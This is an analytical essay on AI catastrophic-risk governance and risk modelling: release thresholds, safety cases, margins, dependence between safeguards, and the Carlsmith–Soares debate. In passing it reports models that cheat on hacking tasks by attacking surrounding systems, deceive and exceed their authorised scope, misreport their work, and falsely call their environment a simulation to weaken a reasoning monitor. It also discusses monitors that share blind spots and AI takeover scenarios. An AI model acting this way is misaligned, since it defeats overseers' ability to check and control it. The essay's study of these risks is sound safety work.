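In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work because its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic had just insisted that it didn't need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to cross the threshold, but that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

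OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers and monitoring, and initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. If there were only 100 independent tests, for example, Astra's true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

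Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done.

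Neither evaluation estimates the probability of a catastrophe, and a company can enforce a standard like this without such an estimate. The standard can be useful even when nobody knows how a tendency to deceive would lead to harm. But comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't establish that it is safe, because the predecessor may itself have been too dangerous. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra available, so the decision meant giving up an upgrade rather than its whole product.

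### The EU Code and SB 53

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.3 calls for them to model risks using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on its meaning.

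The Code also calls for developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, which can be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. When applying the criteria, developers must add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and users who get around the safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code does not specify its size.

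California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
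- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition quantifies the harm but not its probability, so "foreseeable and material" could mean 1 in 100 to one developer and 1 in 100,000 to another. OpenAI uses similar figures but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk in one document and a higher one in another.

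### Safety cases

Developers can set out a "strong argument" as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. It could argue that the model gives novices little help, citing a laboratory trial, or that safeguards stop novices from getting help, citing failed attempts to break those safeguards. A case that establishes both claims still holds if one of them turns out to be wrong.

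Engineers disagree about how to express confidence in such a case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed listing the reasons why a claim might be false and reporting how many the evidence has eliminated, such as seven out of ten. Readers can see what remains in doubt, but the count gives trivial and serious doubts equal weight.

Other engineers use probabilities. Suppose an assessor has confidence c that a release has at most a probability b of causing a catastrophe. If the assessor is wrong, the probability could be anything up to 1, so the worst case is

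P(catastrophe) ≤ c × b + (1 − c)

With 99 per cent confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. The assessor would need about 99.91 per cent confidence to bring the worst case down to 1 in 1,000. A less pessimistic assessor might assume a probability of 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong, which gives a total of about 1 in 5,000, but that assumption is itself an estimate.

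Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is not meant to search widely for scenarios or to estimate their likelihood and severity. They would use risk models as evidence within safety cases. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. The official review found the document full of errors, which it partly blamed on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

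### Choosing the size of a margin

Critics object that a safety margin only moves the estimate somewhere less visible. The allowances in the EU Code show why. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can score T on some test. It might require

s + e + g + 1.645σ < T

where s is the measured score, e is what the test may have missed, g is the expected improvement after release and σ is the standard error of the score. With a threshold of 60, a score of 40, allowances of 5 and 8, and a standard error of 4, the total is 59.6 and the model passes. If the developer expected an improvement of 10 instead of 8, the model would fail.

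Anthropic once specified a sixfold safety margin. It removed the figure in October 2024 because, according to its policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise number.

Defenders can reply that a margin needs fewer estimates than a full risk model. The developer has to judge how far off its tests might be, but not how many terrorists will try to use the model or how many people an epidemic would kill. It can also base the margin on past models. If users pushed its last five models at most 12 points above their test scores, it has some basis for a margin of 12 points. This reply works less well for the threshold, because deciding which score is dangerous requires judging what people could do with the model.

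### When no model can be cleared

A rule that applies whenever developers cannot rule out a danger may eventually apply to every new model. It did not yet do so in 2025, when Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 was not close to the threshold that concerned it with Opus 4. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Leading models now know enough biology to pass the readily available tests, so developers can no longer use those tests to rule out danger, though passing them does not prove that a model is dangerous.

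This matters less if the safeguards impose little burden. Cars have seat belts even though most journeys end safely, and Anthropic now plans to keep its Level 3 protections or improve on them. It matters much more if the required response is to stop. Irving, who wants a pause, could accept a rule that halted every sufficiently advanced model, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object that it restricts people without evidence of danger. A developer could reduce the problem by requiring stronger evidence of danger for more burdensome measures, but it would then need some idea of how likely the danger was.

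### What a proof can cover

Mathematical guarantees would avoid these difficulties if developers could obtain them. Touzet and colleagues consider research on provably safe AI urgent, because other industries build their technology from first principles and can offer firm guarantees against the worst failures. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that such a guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a proof that the AI system avoids them.

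No one can yet prove that a large language model's general behaviour is safe. Researchers have proved narrower properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an image will not change a network's output. But nobody knows how to write "does not help anyone start an epidemic" as a mathematical statement about words, since the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or an attacker. Even with such a statement, a proof would hold only as far as its model of the world was accurate.

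Supporters reply that developers can start with the systems around a model. A computer with no connection to the internet cannot upload a package to PyPI, whatever the model running on it outputs. This kind of guarantee does not require understanding the model, but it holds only if the computer is set up as described, which was not the case in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

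## How dependence between steps and pathways changes the result

A developer that cannot prove a model safe usually adds several safeguards, hoping that if an attacker gets past one, another will stop them. To estimate the remaining risk, an analyst has to know how often the safeguards fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently. If one failure makes others more likely, the product can be far too low. Wrongly assuming that alternative pathways are independent can make the total risk look too high.

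### Chains and alternatives

Suppose each of three safeguards fails in 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, of attacks. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password. That cause operates in 1 per cent of attacks, and each safeguard fails separately in another 9 per cent, so

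P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

This is about eleven times the independent figure, although nine-tenths of the failures are still independent. If every attack that defeats one safeguard also defeats the other two, all three fail in 10 per cent of attacks.

Alternative pathways combine differently from steps, because any one pathway is enough for a catastrophe. If three pathways are independent and each has a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. The chance is only 5 per cent if the pathways always occur together, and 15 per cent if no two ever occur together.

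| Relationship | All three safeguards fail | At least one pathway leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Always occur together | 10% | 5% |
| Exclude one another | 0% | 15% |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore understate the risk of the safeguards failing by a factor of 100, but can overstate the risk from the pathways by a factor of only about three. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.15 in every row of the last column, because expected values add whether or not events are independent. Dependence changes how the catastrophes cluster, however. The probability that all three occur is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they always coincide. This difference matters to a government that could cope with one disaster but not three.

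Most risk models combine alternative pathways with sequences of required steps. For example, a gang might get into a network by any one of several routes, then have to complete every later step. If the gang's skill affects its chance of success on every route and step, assuming independence overstates its chance of getting in and understates its chance of finishing once inside. The analyst has to calculate which error is larger.

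### Shared ignorance

Events can be dependent in a risk model even if none of them influences another. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts disagree about whether AI systems help with this kind of work. Either each step has a 10 per cent chance of success or each has a 90 per cent chance, and an analyst finds the two possibilities equally credible. Each step on its own then has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying gives 0.5³, or 0.125. The correct calculation works out the whole chain under each possibility and then averages:

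P(all three succeed) = ½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³ = 0.365

The true figure is about three times the product. If one success is enough, the same ignorance instead lowers the probability of success, from 87.5 per cent under independence to 63.5 per cent.

Nuclear engineers meet this problem when they estimate the failure rates of two identical valves from the same records. If p is the unknown failure rate, the probability that both valves fail is the average of p², and

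E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

Squaring the average rate leaves out the last term, which grows with the analyst's uncertainty. Drawing a separate random value for each valve in a simulation causes the same error, because it treats one uncertainty as two independent ones. For AI, a single unknown, such as how well benchmark scores predict real hacking ability, may affect every step of an attack.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

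A well-known dispute about dependence in AI risk concerns Carlsmith's chain of six premises, which gave about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses it as an example of a conjunctive model, in which a disaster requires several conditions and so cannot be more likely than the least likely one. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

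Carlsmith's probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, follow the chain rule:

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact no matter how strongly the premises depend on one another, but people find it hard to supply the right numbers. In the three-step example, the first step has a probability of 50 per cent. If it succeeds, that is evidence that the steps are easy, so the second has a probability of 82 per cent, and after two successes the third has a probability of 89 per cent. The product is again 0.365. Someone who gave every step 50 per cent would be ignoring the evidence from the earlier successes.

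In 2016 Yudkowsky named this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance of the nomination. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 facing the later stages, instead of a candidate who had just won the earlier ones.

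Yudkowsky also faulted forecasters for overlooking other routes to the same outcome and for preferring moderate probabilities. These errors let a sceptic make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to assign about 90 per cent to one remaining stage and 80 per cent to the other, which would have sounded overconfident.

One forecast, chosen after an unlikely candidate did well, is weak evidence against splitting up a question. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the outset, and places the error in the chances he gave Trump after four successes. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional, and had deliberately left out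 other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, split questions up "all the time".

Another commenter explained how even careful conditioning can fail. By Kaufman's figures, someone had about a 3 per cent chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make revival more likely. A forecaster would have to imagine such explanations at each of Kaufman's roughly 30 stages.

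### Soares and Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a combined probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and about 1.6 per cent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that the method had produced it. He also thought that if Carlsmith's first premises came true, some underlying force had probably made them true and would make the later ones likely as well.

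Soares also tested himself, putting the probability of catastrophe at 77 per cent using three premises and 69 per cent using Carlsmith's six. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to make his later probabilities extreme enough.

He proposed writing a chain for survival as well. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent likely), an easy technical problem (75 per cent) and a competent research culture (60 per cent). The chance of survival is then 22.5 per cent, and the chance of disaster 77.5 per cent. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related criticism. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this framing may bias estimates of the risk downwards.

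Carlsmith replied that the right number of steps depends on the claim. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them does require several unlikely events. He said that if a hidden factor links the steps, a good argument makes that factor a premise. Silver, for instance, could have asked whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of controlling AI was linked to how soon it arrived or how well society responded. He also did not accept Soares's chain for survival, because humanity might survive without all three conditions. If the chance of all three holding was 22.5 per cent, and humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving otherwise, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46 per cent.

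Carlsmith was more sympathetic to one link between premises. He had been considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because if AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, they may also be able to take power completely. Raising that probability from 40 to 70 per cent would raise his result from 5 to 9 per cent.

Dependence cannot account for the whole gap between 5 and 77 per cent. Even if Carlsmith's six figures were unconditional, the probability that all the premises are true could not exceed 40 per cent, the lowest of the six. Most of the disagreement is about two premises. Soares gave 90 per cent to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build, and 95 per cent to the claim that AI systems' power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost power. Carlsmith gave 40 per cent to each. Replacing only those two of Carlsmith's figures with Soares's raises the result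 to 27 per cent.

Routes that the model leaves out could raise the total, since a catastrophe might happen without satisfying every premise. Soares mentioned systems that somebody deploys by accident even though they don't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepted that such cases exist but doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his total would double to about 10 per cent.

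### Safeguards with a common weakness

A single small event can disable many safeguards. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame ignited the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor had several emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled them. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have given a very small probability of losing them all, because that calculation leaves out the chance of one fire damaging all their cables.

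In the 1970s the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats them all. If each of k identical safeguards fails with probability q, then

P(all k fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ᵏ

The three safeguards with a shared password used this formula with a β of 0.1. Adding more safeguards of the same kind soon stops helping:

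| Number of safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Halving β for three safeguards, for example by having different teams build them, cuts the chance that all fail to about 0.6 per cent. Adding two more safeguards without changing β would leave it at 1 per cent. After the Browns Ferry fire, American regulators similarly required plants to separate or shield duplicate safety equipment so that one fire could not destroy all of it.

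The model is crude because a real cause might defeat only two of three safeguards. Its usefulness also depends on having data to estimate β. Nuclear operators can count how often duplicate pumps have failed together, but AI developers have few comparable records.

The limited evidence available suggests that AI safeguards share weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A developer that looks for one model's mistakes by comparing its answers with a second model's would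 miss every error on which the two agree.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers tends to favour those similar to itself. These studies used test questions, so they do not measure how often two safety monitors would miss the same attack.

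The PyPI incident is closer to that case, because Mythos 5's false claim that its environment was a simulation weakened both the model's restraint and the monitor that read its reasoning.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could defeat them, to see whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. If they all did, using several would give no more protection than using one. A model that hides its aims whenever it expects to be observed could defeat any technique that relies on rewarding good behaviour, whether humans or other AI models give the rewards. The comparison can help a developer choose which techniques to combine, but it does not provide a value for β, because nobody knows how likely the conditions are.

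### Common parents and the phishing network

Analysts who can name the shared cause can put it into the model. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and the nodes that point to it are its parents. The probability of any complete set of values is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The attacker's skill can be a common parent of every step in an attack. The steps are then dependent unless the analyst knows how skilled the attacker is.

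In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues sketched such a network for phishing at the University of California, Berkeley. Its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Other nodes cover the attacker's side, such as an AI model's mastery of language, and the defender's side, such as technical filtering. They offer the network as an illustration and do not calculate a risk with it.

They do collect evidence that could supply values for the nodes. In one experiment, an automated AI system researched its targets and wrote them phishing emails. 54 per cent of recipients clicked through, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing emails. Suppose half of all phishing emails are AI-written in this way, and a company's filter misses 40 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest (both miss rates are invented).

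| Type of email | Filter misses it | Employee clicks if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 40% | 54% | 21.6% |
| Traditional | 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 33% | 11.1% |

Multiplying the two averages would give 7.4 per cent, a third below the correct 11.1 per cent, because the emails that get past the filter are also the ones that fool people. Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. If an employee has clicked on a phishing email, there is a 97 per cent chance that it was AI-written.

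A common parent can also have the opposite effect, so that assuming independence overstates the risk even when the attacker needs both steps. In the experiment with the 54 per cent click rate, the researchers also tested AI as a defence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25 per cent of phishing emails without a false alarm. Suppose a company does not know whether next year's AI models will be weak or strong. With weak models, its filter misses 20 per cent of phishing emails and employees click on 12 per cent of those that arrive. With strong models, the filter misses 3 per cent and employees click on 54 per cent. If both cases are equally likely, the average chance that a phishing email succeeds is 2.0 per cent. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average click rate gives 3.8 per cent, which is too high because it ignores that stronger models improve both the attacks and the filter.

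Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small sample. An estimate of a 30 per cent click rate with the weight of 20 observations counts as 6 clicks in 20. If a later test finds 54 clicks in 100, the combined estimate is 60 in 120, or 50 per cent. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. If an analyst takes the estimates for several nodes from one company's reports, those estimates will probably err in the same direction, and the network will not account for this unless the analyst adds the quality of the source as a parent of those nodes.

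Each extra parent makes a node's probability table harder to fill in because it multiplies the number of rows. A node with k parents, each with two possible values, needs 2ᵏ rows, which is 8 for three parents and 1,024 for ten. With three parents that each have four possible values, as the phishing node for the increase in attack volume does, a node needs 64 rows. Analysts can reduce the work by assuming that each parent acts separately, but this brings back some of the independence assumptions they were trying to avoid.

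The network also cannot contain a feedback loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. But attackers rewrite their emails when a filter improves, and defenders retrain the filter on the new emails. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say that analysts can represent this by giving variables a time index, so that this month's filter affects next month's emails. This makes the model much larger, since ten variables copied for each month of a year become 120. As alternatives, they discuss keeping the network static and replacing it often, or simulating attackers and defenders who respond to one another.

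### Copulas and bounds

Sometimes an analyst believes that quantities rise and fall together but cannot say why. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one without altering any of them. For two quantities X and Y with cumulative distributions F and G,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where C is the copula. If X and Y are independent, C simply multiplies its two inputs. The most familiar alternative, the Gaussian copula, borrows its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it gives the three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time a 1.6 per cent chance of failing together, sixteen times the independent figure.

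Copulas can also represent dependence between quantities such as the number of attacks and the damage from each. Suppose there will be either 10 or 90 successful attacks in a year, at a cost of either $1 million or $9 million per attack, with even odds for each quantity. The expected loss is $250 million if the two quantities are independent, $410 million if the high values always occur together, and $90 million if the high number of attacks always occurs with the low cost.

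Choosing a copula also requires judgement. Two copulas can have the same correlation but differ in how often extreme values coincide, and catastrophes depend on those cases. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks used the Gaussian copula to price bundles of mortgages, which led them to underestimate how many borrowers would default together.

An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still calculate bounds. If the events have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

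max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

the largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The bounds run from 0 to 10 per cent for the three safeguards and from 5 to 15 per cent for the three pathways. They are much more useful for pathways, because a regulator can add up the probabilities of all the known pathways and be sure of not understating their combined risk, provided the individual figures are right. For safeguards, the only guaranteed upper limit is the failure rate of the best one. A developer that wanted a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, without assuming anything about dependence, would need one safeguard that met this standard alone.

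### Why most models still assume independence

A risk model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be dependent, so going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues report in a workshop paper that most current AI risk models assume independence, although the assumption is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, and an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. SaferAI's method makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, but leaves out the likely link between how often attacks succeed and how many people attempt them.

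Estimating all 45 correlations would still not completely describe the ten yes-or-no variables, which takes 1,023 numbers. Suppose tests show that each pair of the three safeguards fails together in exactly 1 per cent of attacks, as independence predicts. All three could still fail together in anything from 0 to 1 per cent of attacks, because the pairs might fail in different attacks or always in the same ones. The 0.1 per cent that independence predicts for all three could therefore be ten times too low, even though every pair passed the test.

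Each parameter added to represent dependence is itself uncertain. Experts who struggle to estimate how often one safeguard fails will find it even harder to estimate how often it fails given that another has failed. Jackson and colleagues warn that the new parameters can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, and they see this as an argument for models with fewer parts.

A developer may not need an exact figure for the dependence. Suppose it will release a model only if an attack has less than a 1 per cent chance of defeating all three safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance is 0.1 per cent, well below the limit. In the beta-factor model, the chance reaches the limit when β is about 9 per cent. The developer can then ask its engineers, and outsiders who have tried to break the safeguards, whether they are confident that fewer than one failure in eleven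 has a cause that would defeat all three.

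## Uncertain inputs, wrong models and missing pathways

This check on the three safeguards assumes that each fails in 10 per cent of attacks, and that every attacker has to get past all of them. If a failure rate is uncertain, analysts can replace it with a range of values. But no range of failure rates covers an attacker who steals the AI model's weights and runs the model without any safeguards.

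### Means and medians

Suppose an attack has two steps. The chance of success at each step could be 10, 50 or 90 per cent, all equally credible, and learning one step's value would reveal nothing about the other's. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then has nine equally credible values:

| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
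| First step 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First step 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean of the nine results is 25 per cent, the same as 50 per cent times 50 per cent, but the median is only 9 per cent. A low value at either step makes the result low even if the other value is high, because an attack is never more likely to succeed than its hardest step. A few large results, such as the 81 per cent, raise the mean. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6 per cent and the median is 0.2 per cent.

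The mean of a product follows a simple rule:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y rise and fall together, and is zero if they are independent. There is no similar general rule for medians.

A health economist writing under the name Froolow applied this to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises to ask about the risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each premise, respondents assumed that the earlier ones were true.

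| Statement | Average, all | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| There will be strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody will deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI will gain the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
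| That will be an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Froolow then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. Their geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply, was 1.6 per cent. (The geometric mean of 1 and 81 per cent, for example, is 9 per cent.) Froolow took 1.6 per cent as the best estimate and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

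The calculation is correct, but the 1.6 per cent is the wrong figure for most decisions. Suppose nine worlds in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a 50 per cent risk. People who do not know which world they are in face a 5 per cent risk, although the median world has none. A developer comparing expected losses with benefits needs the average risk, which here is 5 per cent.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, reproduced the effect by adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's original figures. The median fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly moved. They call the apparent fall in risk "only an illusion" and point out that it reverses if the model instead describes what survival requires. If six things must go right for survival, and each has a chance of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, the median chance of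 survival is 0.2 per cent, so by the same reasoning uncertainty would make catastrophe look almost certain.

Froolow borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations. It works there because they wanted the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, which depends on the whole distribution and not just on its mean. If a coin flip had decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but the probability of none would be one half.

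The survey's simulated "worlds" combine different people's opinions, and Froolow accepts that the result describes what this community believes. Picking each answer from a different person also treats the answers as independent, although someone who expects unsafe AI to be easy to build may also expect it to be hard to stop. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations, which have the same effect as shared ignorance about the steps of an attack. Respondents who were asked directly for the overall risk gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

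The spread of results is still useful to anyone who can find out more before acting. Froolow recommends preparing separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spending much more on learning which one we live in. In the simulations, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power.

### Changing the model

Martin and colleagues built their model so that users could replace its assumptions with their own. They can set Carlsmith's six probabilities with sliders or load the answers of the experts who reviewed his report. They can also choose how much uncertainty to add and how much weight to give each expert.

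The result can change most when the model uses a different person's estimates. Carlsmith's own estimates give 5 per cent, the median reviewer's give 9.15 per cent, and Soares's six give 69 per cent. The reviewers nearly agreed that losing all power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, but their probabilities for when the technology would arrive were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

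Because the model multiplies the six probabilities, raising the lowest ones to 100 per cent would increase the result the most. Raising either of Carlsmith's two 40 per cent figures that far would multiply the result by 2.5, while raising the final 95 per cent would multiply it by only 1.05.

Users can also mix in an "outside view", an estimate based on broad comparisons instead of a chain of events. The fate of animals that had to compete with humans, for example, suggests a high risk, while the poor record of past predictions of doom suggests a low one. Suppose the six premises give 9.15 per cent and a user's outside view is 2 per cent. If the premises get three times the weight of the outside view, the combined estimate is 7.4 per cent. With equal weights, which participants in a workshop on the model recommended, it is 5.6 per cent.

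No slider changes the chain of six premises. Some workshop participants described takeovers that would not fit the chain well, such as AI systems quietly gaining control through manipulation and economic pressure without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Others wanted to split the third premise, because the difficulty of building safe systems and the likelihood of building unsafe ones are separate questions. Martin and colleagues suggest comparing Carlsmith's chain with a model in which survival requires several successes, and treating the choice between the two models as uncertain too.

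They argue that even an imperfect model helps opponents discuss particular assumptions. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After analysts introduced a model of the options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. That dispute was easier in one respect, because people knew much more about removing oil platforms than anyone knows about controlling superhuman AI.

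### Averaging several models

Analysts who cannot choose between models can run several and compare the results, an approach called an ensemble. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop increasingly favoured ensembles, which climate scientists and epidemiologists already use. If models with different assumptions agree, analysts can be more confident in the result. If the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

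Bayesian model averaging combines the models' answers into one:

P(catastrophe) = sum of P(catastrophe | model k) × P(model k | evidence)

Each model's weight is its initial credibility multiplied by the probability it assigned to what then happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose model A predicts an average of two minor AI incidents a year and assigns a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10,000, while model B predicts an average of six incidents and assigns a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000. Analysts initially consider the models equally credible, and then five incidents occur in a year. The probability of five incidents was 3.6 per cent under model A and 16.1 per cent under model B, so their weights become 18 and 82 per cent. The weighted average probability of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 1,200.

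Weather forecasters can learn how much weight to give each model because they see every day how each one performed. For AI catastrophes, the weights have to come from less severe incidents, and a model that predicts those well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

Averaging also cannot correct an omission that all the models share. Because the weights sum to 1, the method gives no weight to the possibility that every model is wrong. If both models leave out a pathway with a probability of 1 in 200, the average stays at about 1 in 1,200, and adding ten similar models would only make it look more reliable. Shared omissions are a danger in AI risk modelling because few independent models exist. When Froolow searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for each step towards an AI catastrophe, all eleven results were either Carlsmith's report or reviews of it that kept his six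 premises.

### When the argument is wrong

A model's estimate is the probability of a catastrophe if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone using the estimate must also allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

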